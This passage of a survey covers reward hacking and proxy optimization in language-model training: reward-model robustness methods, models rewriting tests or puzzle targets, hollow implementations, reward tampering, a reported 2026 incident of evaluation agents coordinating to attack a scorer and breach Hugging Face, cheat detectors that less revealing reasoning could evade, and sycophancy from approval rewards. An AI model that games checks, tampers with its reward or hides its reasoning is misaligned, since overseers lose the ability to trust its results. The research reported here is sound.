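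Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy performed. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. The training and test comparisons came from the same range of behaviour, but optimization took the robots outside it.

### Making the score independent of length

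More recent work tries to build reward models that respond only to the causes of quality. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aim for counterfactual invariance, meaning an answer would get the same score if its length, or some other spurious factor, had been different and everything not affected by that factor had stayed the same. Checking this directly would require matched versions of each answer, which are hard to produce, so they instead require the score to be statistically independent of the factor. They sort answers into bins by length, measure how much the distribution of scores differs between bins, and add this difference to the training loss as a penalty. In a second, "conditional" version, they apply the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

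Wang and colleagues call independence "merely a necessary condition" for invariance. A small example shows why it isn't sufficient. Let informativeness X and some noise both be normal with variance 1, and let

length = X + noise, and quality = X.

The score X − 0.5 × length is independent of length, so it incurs no penalty. But adding a unit of padding to an answer lowers this score by 0.5, so it isn't invariant, and a policy could raise it just by writing less.

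In this example, the score doesn't need to be independent of length. The perfect score is X, which ignores padding but has a correlation of 0.71 with length because informative answers are longer, so the penalty would rule it out. Independence is necessary in Wang and colleagues' causal graph, where no common cause links length to the parts of the answer that length doesn't affect. The conditional version partly avoids the problem, because a perfect score doesn't vary with length among answers of equal quality. But whether an answer was preferred or rejected is only a rough guide to its quality.

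Wang and colleagues tested their method after PPO, which is more informative than measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons. In one test, they inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." into 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. With a standard reward model, the trained policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. This fell to 63% with the basic penalty and 20% with the conditional one. However, the user's suggestion in these prompts was always correct, so the test measured how often the policy used a stock phrase, not whether it would agree with a mistake.

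In another test, models classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food. On restaurant reviews that mentioned prices, the conditional penalty nearly eliminated the bias and raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. On film reviews that mentioned music, it also reduced the bias but lowered accuracy from 74% to 56%, while the basic penalty raised accuracy to 88%. For length bias, both versions of the penalty did better than a standard reward model with a length penalty.

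The designer has to name each factor in advance and decide that it is spurious. If a story needs a thousand words, a score that ignores length will not reflect that.

### Editing the causes of quality

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) starts from the causes of quality instead. Its method, Crome, prompts a language model to list the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one of these attributes while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version in each pair.

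Crome also takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the reward model learns to score them equally, even if one is longer or better formatted. This method doesn't require a list of spurious features. But it assumes that what the model learns from irrelevant answers carries over to relevant ones, and the model could instead learn to ignore length only when an answer is off topic.

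With one 9-billion-parameter base model, an ordinary reward model was 81.2% accurate on RewardBench, a standard set of held-out comparisons, and Crome was 87.8% accurate. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety and reasoning questions, and the two were about equally accurate on easy chat questions. A second benchmark makes changes, such as paraphrasing, that should not affect the ranking. Crome did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change.

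Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome under best-of-n selection, with GPT-4 as the judge. At n = 4, Crome's choice beat the ordinary reward model's in 28% of comparisons and lost in 14%. At n = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Crome won more often at n = 32 because there were fewer ties. Its share of the decided comparisons stayed at about two thirds, so its advantage held up under stronger selection but didn't grow. They did not train a policy on Crome's rewards with reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how well Crome works when a policy moves much further from ordinary answers.

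Srivastava and colleagues prove that ideal edits of this kind let a reward model recover the true causes, even when there are a great many spurious features. The theorem assumes that no spurious feature is an effect of a cause of quality. Length breaks that assumption, because making an answer more informative usually makes it longer. They recognize that such links exist in practice, and use the unrelated questions partly to deal with them.

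### Separating two kinds of information

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a reward model designed to work without a list of either causes or correlates. CausalRM splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one, labeled causal. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while that part is trained to make the predictor fail. CausalRM must also be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, so that it can't simply discard information.

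Yang and colleagues sorted the preferred answers to mathematics problems into bins by length. CausalRM's average score varied between bins with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other reward models' averages varied much more, and those models tended to give longer answers lower scores. Using only preferred answers holds quality roughly constant, but the test still compares different answers, because Yang and colleagues did not lengthen the same answer to see whether its score changed.

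They also ran PPO with each reward model and checked the policies' final answers against the correct ones. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods. The table shows averages over the two problem sets that resembled the training data.

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Correct final answers after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 66.9% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
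| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

CausalRM did best on both measures, although its lead over GoalRM was small. InfoRM was less than 2 points behind the standard model on held-out comparisons, but training on it made the policy much worse while its predicted reward kept rising. The middle column alone would have given a developer little warning of this decline.

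On open-ended conversations similar to the training data, another language model judged the CausalRM policy's response better in 55% of comparisons and the standard policy's better in 12%, with the rest tied. Yang and colleagues also tested a stock phrase by adding "Sure, here is the response:" mostly to preferred answers in the training data. The standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. This test measured accuracy only on held-out comparisons, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained on CausalRM would have overused the phrase.

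It is unclear why CausalRM's separation should find the causes of quality. The part labeled causal is trained to predict people's choices, and a feature that raters like for bad reasons predicts those choices as well as one they like for good reasons. If raters prefer long answers, the training objective favors putting information about length in the causal part. The good results after PPO are evidence that the method helps, but not that it has identified the causes of quality.

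### Removing one correlate can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, examined what a policy does when developers remove one easy source of reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened answers, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its score on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

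Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy had moved from one correlate of quality to another. Confident wording also tends to raise the score, and once extra length was penalized, the policy relied on confidence. Some of the change could instead be a direct effect of the length penalty. Expressing doubt and working out an answer both take words, so a strong enough penalty might remove both. Length would then have been partly a cause of quality in these answers, and the penalty would have removed something useful.

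They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the policy to another correlate. This holds even if the true quality of every answer in the collection is known, because the outcome depends on the answers the policy will write after training. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to certify success. They recommend optimizing at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, by best-of-n or by training, and then measuring correctness and any change in length, confidence and sycophancy.

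## What happens when models are rewarded for passing tests or winning approval?

Developers can reward a model without training a separate reward model. They can run tests on its code and reward a pass, or reward conversational answers that get a thumbs-up from users. A correct program usually passes its tests and a helpful answer usually pleases its reader, so both proxies are effects of good work. As with any effect proxy, the result of optimizing them depends on the easiest way to produce the effect.

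Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Countdown-Code*. A model had to write a function that finds the largest divisor of n smaller than n. It could see two tests, for n = 3 and n = 7. Both numbers are prime, so the right answer is 1 each time. The model wrote a function that always returns 1, which passes both tests but is wrong for n = 4, where the answer is 2.

| Route to the reward | When the reward is passing tests | When the reward is approval |
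|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Write a program that works | Give a correct and useful answer |
| Satisfying the check without doing the task | Return the outputs that the tests expect | Flatter the reader, or make a wrong answer convincing |
| Changing the check | Rewrite the tests | Change what the reader regards as a good answer |

### Early evidence of tampering

In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. This happened in less than 1% of attempts. Retraining the models to stop gaming the earlier tasks didn't eliminate the behavior, and neither did training them to be harmless.

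Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed this experiment and 18 other studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). They asked whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and applied outside the laboratory. They gave Denison and colleagues' study a middling score on all three and judged its evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that models will tamper.

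Denison and colleagues had led the models from mild gaming to tampering in steps, and the reviewers' main doubt was whether ordinary training would do the same. The reviewers looked for studies only up to August 2025, so their verdict doesn't cover the 2026 experiments, whose training was more ordinary.

### A puzzle with an editable test

Khalifa and colleagues used the number game Countdown. A model might have to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 with ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. It receives one file with the puzzle and a space for the answer, and another with the test. It must return both files, so it can edit either.

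The proxy M is 1 if the returned test passes, and the goal G is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. The researchers trained the models on M, plus a small reward for correct formatting, and used G only to measure the results. They counted a case as reward hacking when M was 1 and G was 0.

During training, six of eight Llama and Qwen models (3 to 8 billion parameters) got better at the puzzles without learning to cheat, although cheating would have earned the same reward. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat.

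In a second experiment, the models first learned from 15,599 worked examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed its test, so they kept the successful cheats too. The cheats made up about 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200.

Reinforcement learning then made cheating the normal behaviour in some models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had stayed honest in the first experiment, cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. The outcome therefore depends on the behaviours a model already tends to produce when training begins, as well as on the reward.

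The share of cheating examples also mattered. Each set had 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at cheating about 19% of the time with the 5% set, but reached roughly 45% to 52% with the other two. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three, but got there sooner when the share was larger.

The models also cheated in different ways, depending on how they had been trained.

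| Model | Training | Cheating rate | What the cheating model changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Examples, then reinforcement learning | 96.3% | The test, every time |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning only | 60.7% | The target number, every time |

In one case, the smaller model failed to make 57, found an expression that came to 175, and changed the target to 175. The test still worked correctly, but on a different puzzle. In the causal diagrams' terms, this is input tampering, while replacing the test is reward function tampering.

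Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary programming exercises from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, showing them up to three tests per exercise and hiding the rest. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 4% before any of this training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 3% to 38%. On harder exercises, the rates after training were 10% and 14%, respectively.

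Here the models mostly wrote code tailored to the visible tests, like the function that always returns 1, instead of editing the tests. This suggests they had learned something more general than a single trick. Another AI model judged which solutions were cheats, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial, so these rates are less certain than those for the puzzle.

### When honest work earns too little

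In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied how cheating develops during training. They trained Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems. Code that ran earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3. The models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, but no prompt told them to.

Both models went through the same three phases, in each of five repeated runs:

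1. **Failed cheating.** For about the first ten steps of training, many attempts rewrote the tests. The new tests still checked the code properly, and the model's own solution usually failed them.
2. **Honest attempts.** Cheating earned little, so the models shifted towards solving the problems. They succeeded only occasionally.
3. **Successful cheating.** From about step 25, the models began to write tests that could not fail, and this soon took over.

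A rough calculation shows why training favored cheating over honest work. A model that solves 15% of the problems averages about 0.95 points per attempt, even if all its code runs. An attempt that rewrites the test so that it always passes gets 3.5. The training algorithm also compares 16 attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every honest attempt at a hard problem fails, a single successful cheat scores well above that average and is reinforced.

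Wu and Tang tested this explanation by changing how much reward honest work earned. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never reached the third phase. Llama solved fewer of them and still went back to cheating. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step, and lowering that limit from 50 to 10 made both models turn to cheating sooner. The change in behaviour therefore came from the relative rewards for honest work and cheating.

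The table compares these models with others trained on the same problems without access to the tests.

| Model | Could rewrite tests in training | Cheating rate | LeetCode problems solved | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |

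The training problems came from LeetCode. Wu and Tang gave every model access to the tests when measuring cheating and removed that access when measuring solving. Some of the drop in solving may come from models failing because they keep trying to rewrite tests they can't reach, rather than from lost skill.

Wu and Tang acknowledge that denying a model access to its tests is simpler than their proposed remedy, but they gave access so that they could watch cheating develop. Their remedy measures a pattern in the model's internal activity that tends to accompany shortcuts, and lowers the reward when the pattern is strong. In Phi-4-mini, this penalty cut cheating from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of LeetCode problems solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. A penalty based on another AI model's judgement cut cheating to 31.6%.

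Khalifa and colleagues compared remedies on the model most prone to cheating. Instructions not to edit the test reduced cheating but also lowered honest performance. With the stricter wording, the model stopped solving puzzles. Penalizing edits worked better and required only an automatic comparison of the returned files with the originals. Removing the cheating examples, 1.2% of the total, before training worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, even though cheating could still earn the reward.

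### Programs that do nothing

Locking the tests does not stop a model from writing a program that passes them without doing the job. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for this kind of weakness in 1,860 tasks from public benchmarks for AI agents, including configuring a server, writing a script and training a model. They told agents to look for ways to pass the checks without solving the tasks as intended, and confirmed that this was possible in 331 tasks (18%).

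They collected 3,632 successful cheats by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Of these, 2,243 (62%) included what they call a hollow implementation, which passes the tests but contains no meaningful logic. In 1,071 cases the agent made up the expected output instead of computing it. In 428 it replaced or altered system programs or standard software libraries. One cheat can count in several categories.

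These figures don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because the agents had been told to try to cheat. Despite that instruction, 1,216 of the 6,289 attempts solved the task legitimately, and 1,027 of those were Claude's. The study is better evidence about the tests. If a program can pass a test without doing the task, a pass is weak evidence of good work, even if no agent has exploited the weakness yet.

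*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* uses the same count of 2,243 and classifies hollow implementations as extremal failures in Garrabrant's scheme. They seem to fit better as causal failures, because a pass-or-fail test has no extreme values to reach and a hollow program raises the proxy without advancing the goal.

Penalizing cheats during training requires detecting them, which is harder when the agent hasn't edited a file. Bercovich and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how suspicious each attempt looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, it caught 82% of the cheats when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it could see only the actions and their results. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes a much smaller detector that caught 83% of cheats with the reasoning included, while a version trained without the reasoning caught 23%. If training penalized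 whatever such a detector flagged, an agent could avoid the penalty by not cheating or by writing less revealing reasoning.

### Agents that wanted to understand the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did and why. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

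According to a summary by one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive the investigators found in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Other motives included getting solutions to particular tasks, or resources that the group could share. Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

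Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the tasks. But they mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they spent much of their later effort making the cheats look legitimate or interfering with the scoring. A check for cheating, or even the belief that there is one, can make honest work more attractive. It can also give an agent a reason to attack the check, if the agent has the means and no easier way to succeed.

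The agent that set up the message board had concluded that its own task had no legitimate solution. This resembles the condition that brought cheating back in Wu and Tang's experiments, but nobody has varied the difficulty of these tasks to see whether that caused the behavior. The evidence is also limited to about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week that OpenAI chose. An agent's written reasoning may leave out some of its reasons. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, so the proportions may not apply to other models.

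The incident shows that an agent may pursue a score during an evaluation, even if nobody is using that score to train it, but not how the agents came to do so. Greenblatt adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover that period.

### Checkable rewards also teach real skills

Rewarding answers that a program can check has made language models much more capable. Khalifa and colleagues call this training essential to building reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Wu and Tang say that reinforcement learning has substantially improved models at mathematics, programming and following instructions.

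Mathematics suits this method because the usual proxy is very close to the goal. Suppose the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the model can't see or change the answer key. A random guess is right once in a thousand attempts on average, so a model that regularly gets the reward must have found some way to work out the answers. The check is much weaker for yes-or-no problems, because guessing is right half the time.

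A right answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that rewards for correct answers usually ignore the steps between the question and the answer. A model can make two mistakes that cancel out, or guess and then invent an explanation. This may not matter much if people need only the answer. If they want to learn from the explanation or rely on it elsewhere, a correct answer is only a proxy for what they want.

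The cheating experiments also contain evidence of real improvement. Six of the eight Countdown models got better at the puzzles when trained with the same reward that led the other two to cheat. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier programming problems honestly even though it could have rewritten the tests. An imperfect test can teach a skill as long as honest attempts succeed often enough and the model doesn't find an easier way to pass.

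Researchers therefore need to measure whether the gains are real. Wu and Tang removed access to the tests before counting solved problems, and Khalifa and colleagues checked each answer against the original puzzle. In both cases, a model that had only learned to change the check would have scored badly.

### Why a proof checker is harder to fool

A formal proof consists of a statement and an argument for it, written in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. The checker tests whether every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. If the checker is correct and accepts the argument, the statement has been proved.

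Passing a test is only evidence that a program works, because a bad program can pass too. But when the goal is a valid proof of a given statement, a model can't satisfy the check without doing the task. An accepted proof meets the goal even if it is ugly, needlessly long or found by trial and error.

The function that always returned 1 shows the difference. Its two tests covered only n = 3 and n = 7. A proof would have to show that, for every whole number n above 1:

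- the output is smaller than n
- the output divides n exactly
- no larger number below n divides n.

The function fails the last condition at n = 4, so no valid proof exists. More optimization can only lead the model to write a program that works and prove it correct, or to attack the checker or the statement.

Attacks on a proof checker pose the same problem as in Countdown-Code. An answer checked against the original puzzle can pass only if it solves the puzzle, but the models cheated because they could edit the test or the puzzle before the check ran. A proof checker likewise needs to run where the model can't change it, and must reject proofs that add new axioms or leave steps unproved. Developers can also run a second, independent checker to guard against bugs in the first.

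Errors in the formal statement are harder to rule out. The checker confirms that the proof matches the statement, but it can't tell whether the statement says what people meant. It can go wrong in several ways:

- **A missing requirement.** Suppose the statement about a sorting program says only that its output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The statement also has to say that the output contains the same items as the input.
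- **Contradictory assumptions.** If a theorem assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion about that number follows, because no such number exists.
- **Unexpected definitions.** In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A formula that looks familiar on paper may mean something different in the formal language.

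Optimization can make such errors matter more. When a theorem is hard, a mistake that makes its formal version easy may allow the quickest proof, and a model that searches widely is likely to find it. The proof will be valid, so people may notice the mistake only when they read the formal statement.

If the model also writes the statement, it can choose one that is easy to prove. The model that changed 57 to 175 did something similar. Developers can avoid this by setting the statement in advance, but someone still has to check that it matches the original question. If another AI model does the checking, the reward again depends partly on a judge's approval.

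Formal proof is also limited to goals that people can state precisely. A proof can establish that a program sorts every list correctly, but not that its users wanted a sorted list. Mathematicians often want a proof to help them understand why a theorem is true. An accepted proof that nobody can follow doesn't do that, so acceptance is only a proxy for understanding.

### Approval without better answers

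Most of what people want from a chatbot can't be checked exactly, so developers rely on approval. In a 2024 study, Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models gave no more correct answers than before, but they were better at persuading people to accept wrong ones, so people judged more of the answers to be correct.

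On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its initial view was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the test and homework marks, a combined reward works only while the signals that are harder to fake have enough weight. OpenAI did not publish results for each change separately, so its account doesn't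 show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. In a trial comparing a small number of users on the update with users on the existing version, people seemed to like the update. But the trial measured approval, which the update had been trained to win, so it could not distinguish a more helpful model from a more flattering one. Automated test results were generally good too, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy.

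Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had no precise measure of sycophancy, but their judgement depended less on the signal that OpenAI had optimized. The company has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the metrics are good.

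In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may like an answer today and regret following its advice next month, but the rating records only today's reaction. Over a longer period, a chatbot might also change what its users expect from a good answer, which would be equivalent to rewriting the tests. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that this happened.

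An AI judge, like a flattered user, can give higher ratings to answers that are no more accurate. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system whose tasks included identifying defects and explaining its findings. An automatic process revised the system's instructions to raise its scores from the judge. After one revision, the judge passed 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%. The system had started using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its defect reports were no more accurate than before.

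In this case, the new instructions changed the model's behaviour without any retraining, and they applied to every later input. People can read instructions much more easily than they can interpret a model's parameters, so they may spot a shortcut sooner in instructions. But as Wahi points out, a short, harmless-looking change can have a large effect that is hard to predict from the text.

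## Can one tell in advance whether a proxy will hold?

Past records alone usually can't show whether a proxy will hold. A company's data on open-source contributions and programming skill may look the same whether contributing builds skill or skilled people contribute more. Miller and colleagues proved that any method guaranteed to find a rule that improves the goal would also have to determine the direction of causation.

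### Why good incentives give away the arrows

Imagine a program that never fails at designing incentives. The company gives it a goal, past data and the cost of every change that people could make. The program returns a rule that raises the goal on average, or reports that no such rule exists. The company already knows which variables are directly connected, but not the directions of the arrows. It can find them as follows:

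1. Pick two connected variables, such as contributions and skill, and call skill the goal.
2. Tell the program that people can change their contributions for free, and that any other change costs more than a good score is worth.
3. If the program returns a rule, contributions must affect skill. If it finds none, the arrow runs from skill to contributions, and no change in contributions could have helped.
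4. Repeat this for every connected pair.

Asking one question per arrow is enough to recover the whole causal graph. Past data can't in general determine that graph, so the program must have had another source of causal knowledge.

The proof assumes that whenever one variable affects another, some change in the first raises the average of the second. This holds in a broad class of models where noise is added to each variable. It fails if G = M × noise and the noise averages zero, because M then affects how widely G varies but not its average. The program would find no rule, and the company would wrongly conclude that G affects M.

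Miller and colleagues say that their theorems "are not hardness results per se". A company can still run an experiment to find the causal arrows, rely on what it knows about programming, or pick a rule that happens to work. Knowing the arrows isn't enough to tell whether a proxy will hold, because the costs of honest work and faking also affect what people do. Some researchers assume that an action always costs more if it improves the goal more. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a cost function would also reveal the arrows, so this assumption doesn't avoid the causal question.

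### Letting people respond to the score

One way to get causal information is to publish a scoring rule and observe the results. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, give the example of a university whose records show that an applicant's school marks and the make of car the parents drive to the visit day both predict success.

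In the model, success is a weighted sum of an applicant's features plus noise, and a feature that has no effect has a weight of 0. The university publishes its estimate of the weights. Each applicant then spends a limited budget on whichever feature raises their score most per unit spent. From time to time, the university re-estimates the weights by ordinary least-squares regression on all the data so far.

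Suppose that in the old records each applicant's car rating and success at university both equal the applicant's mark. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these records perfectly, and the university happens to choose 0.2 for marks and 0.8 for cars. The next applicants hire cars rated one unit higher but do no better at university, so the formula overestimates each applicant's success by 0.8. Only a weight of 1 on marks and 0 on cars fits both years. If the university had put most of the weight on marks, applicants would have studied more and their results would have improved. Those records would also have shown that the right weights are 1 for marks and 0 for cars.

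Bechavod and colleagues prove that repeating this process eventually recovers all the weights. The university must choose suitably between weights that fit equally well, because otherwise it might never reward some features, and nobody would change them.

The method can also mislead when people fake their improvements. If students cheat in an exam, their marks rise without any learning, so the university might conclude that marks, and perhaps the knowledge behind them, don't matter. The method can't separate the effects of two features that people always change together. The model also gives each feature the same weight however high its value, so it leaves out causes that stop helping past a certain level.

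The drawback is that the university admits some students because of their cars while it learns which features matter. It could test one feature at a time instead, but Bechavod and colleagues note that a bank, for example, may not want to ignore most of what it knows about its customers just to find this out.

### Comparing experiments instead of people

Large online platforms can gather evidence more easily because they run more than 10,000 randomized experiments a year. In these experiments, known as A/B tests, some users get a changed version of the product and others don't. Most tests last no more than a few weeks, but the platforms care about what users do over months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities have learned about predicting long-term effects from short-term results.

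A video service might use hours watched as a proxy for whether people keep their subscriptions. People with more free time watch more and also stay longer, so the two are correlated across individuals. A feature that automatically plays the next episode may increase viewing, but it doesn't give anyone more free time. Comparing experiments is therefore a better test than comparing individuals. Each experiment is one data point, with an effect on hours watched and an effect on subscriptions. Random assignment makes free time about equal in both groups, so free time can't create a link between the two effects. If experiments that raised viewing more also tended to raise subscriptions more, viewing is a useful proxy for that kind of change.

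A common method, the **surrogate index**, combines several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. Analysts then compare the average prediction in the two groups of a new experiment. They often learn the prediction formula from users' past behaviour, which reintroduces confounding. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two further assumptions. The first is Prentice's criterion, that once the index is known, the treatment carries no more information about the long-term outcome. The second is that short-term and long-term outcomes are related in the same way in the old data and the new experiment. A permanent change to a product can easily break the first assumption, because it goes on affecting users after the test period.

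Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements people heard. Researchers compared the measured effects with estimates from a range of methods that used only observational data. Those estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

Netflix got better results with a very simple index. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms, containing 1,098 changed versions. They used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its 63-day average, then compared the decisions these predictions would have led to with decisions based on all 63 days.

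| Comparison with the 63-day result | Result |
|---|---|
| Statistical conclusions that agreed | About 95% |
| Versions the index would have launched that the 63-day result also supported | 79% |
| Versions the 63-day result supported that the index would also have launched | 65% |
| Versions the index would have launched that were significantly harmful at 63 days | 0 |

The 95% agreement overstates how good the proxy is, because most versions had no significant effect by either measure. The proxy missed a third of the good versions, but shorter tests allow more versions to be tested, which can make up for the loss. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this would take about 53% more tests, while two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. But the proxy in this study was close to the goal to begin with, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. Two months is also a short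 time to find out whether a change drives people away.

Sigerson and colleagues describe several changes whose effects reversed later:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some content-quality signals from its ranking | Higher activity on most measures after a month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
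| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

Most of the experts thought such reversals were rare and that publications overrepresent them because they are interesting. They also agreed that little systematic public evidence exists. All three cases involve the quality or relevance of what users see, which suggests that short-term engagement is a particularly risky proxy in that area.

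Comparisons across experiments can also mislead because the same users supply both estimates. If the treated group happens to contain unusually keen users, both its viewing and its subscriptions will look better, even if the change did nothing. Bibaut (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, warns that this can badly bias the comparison when effects are small. Suppose the true effects on M and G are unrelated and each has a variance of 1 across experiments. If the sampling errors have a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.6, the estimated effects will have a correlation of 0.48. With ten times as many users in each experiment, that correlation falls to 0.17. Analysts can also make the errors independent by splitting each experiment's users at random and estimating the effect on M from one half and the effect on G from the other.

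When an experiment also measures the goal, but imprecisely, analysts can combine the two measures. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives how much weight each should get from the relationship between the true effects on the two measures in past experiments. Analysts should rely less on the proxy when they can measure the goal more precisely. With the values in Chou's simulation, where the true effects have a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the proxy 93% of the weight with 1,000 users in each group, but 11% with 20,000.

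Even a proxy that has done well across experiments may fail for a new kind of change. Sigerson and colleagues give an example that one expert called "metric gaming". A team finds that experiments which raised engagement on day 7 also tended to raise it on day 60. The team then starts sending users a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 goes up, but not for the reasons that had linked it to engagement on day 60.

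### Testing a reward model by training on it

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons resembles a correlation across users, because it is measured on answers that already exist. The equivalent of an A/B test is to train a policy on the reward model and measure whether the policy's answers improve.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick out the good answer from four, in areas such as mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. The researchers also had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from the same language model. Scores on the benchmark predicted the quality of the chosen answers well, with a correlation of 0.87.

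They then used 17 reward models to train that language model with PPO, and the benchmark was much less informative. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring ones gave little or no improvement. These had been trained from a different starting model than the policy, or on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training.

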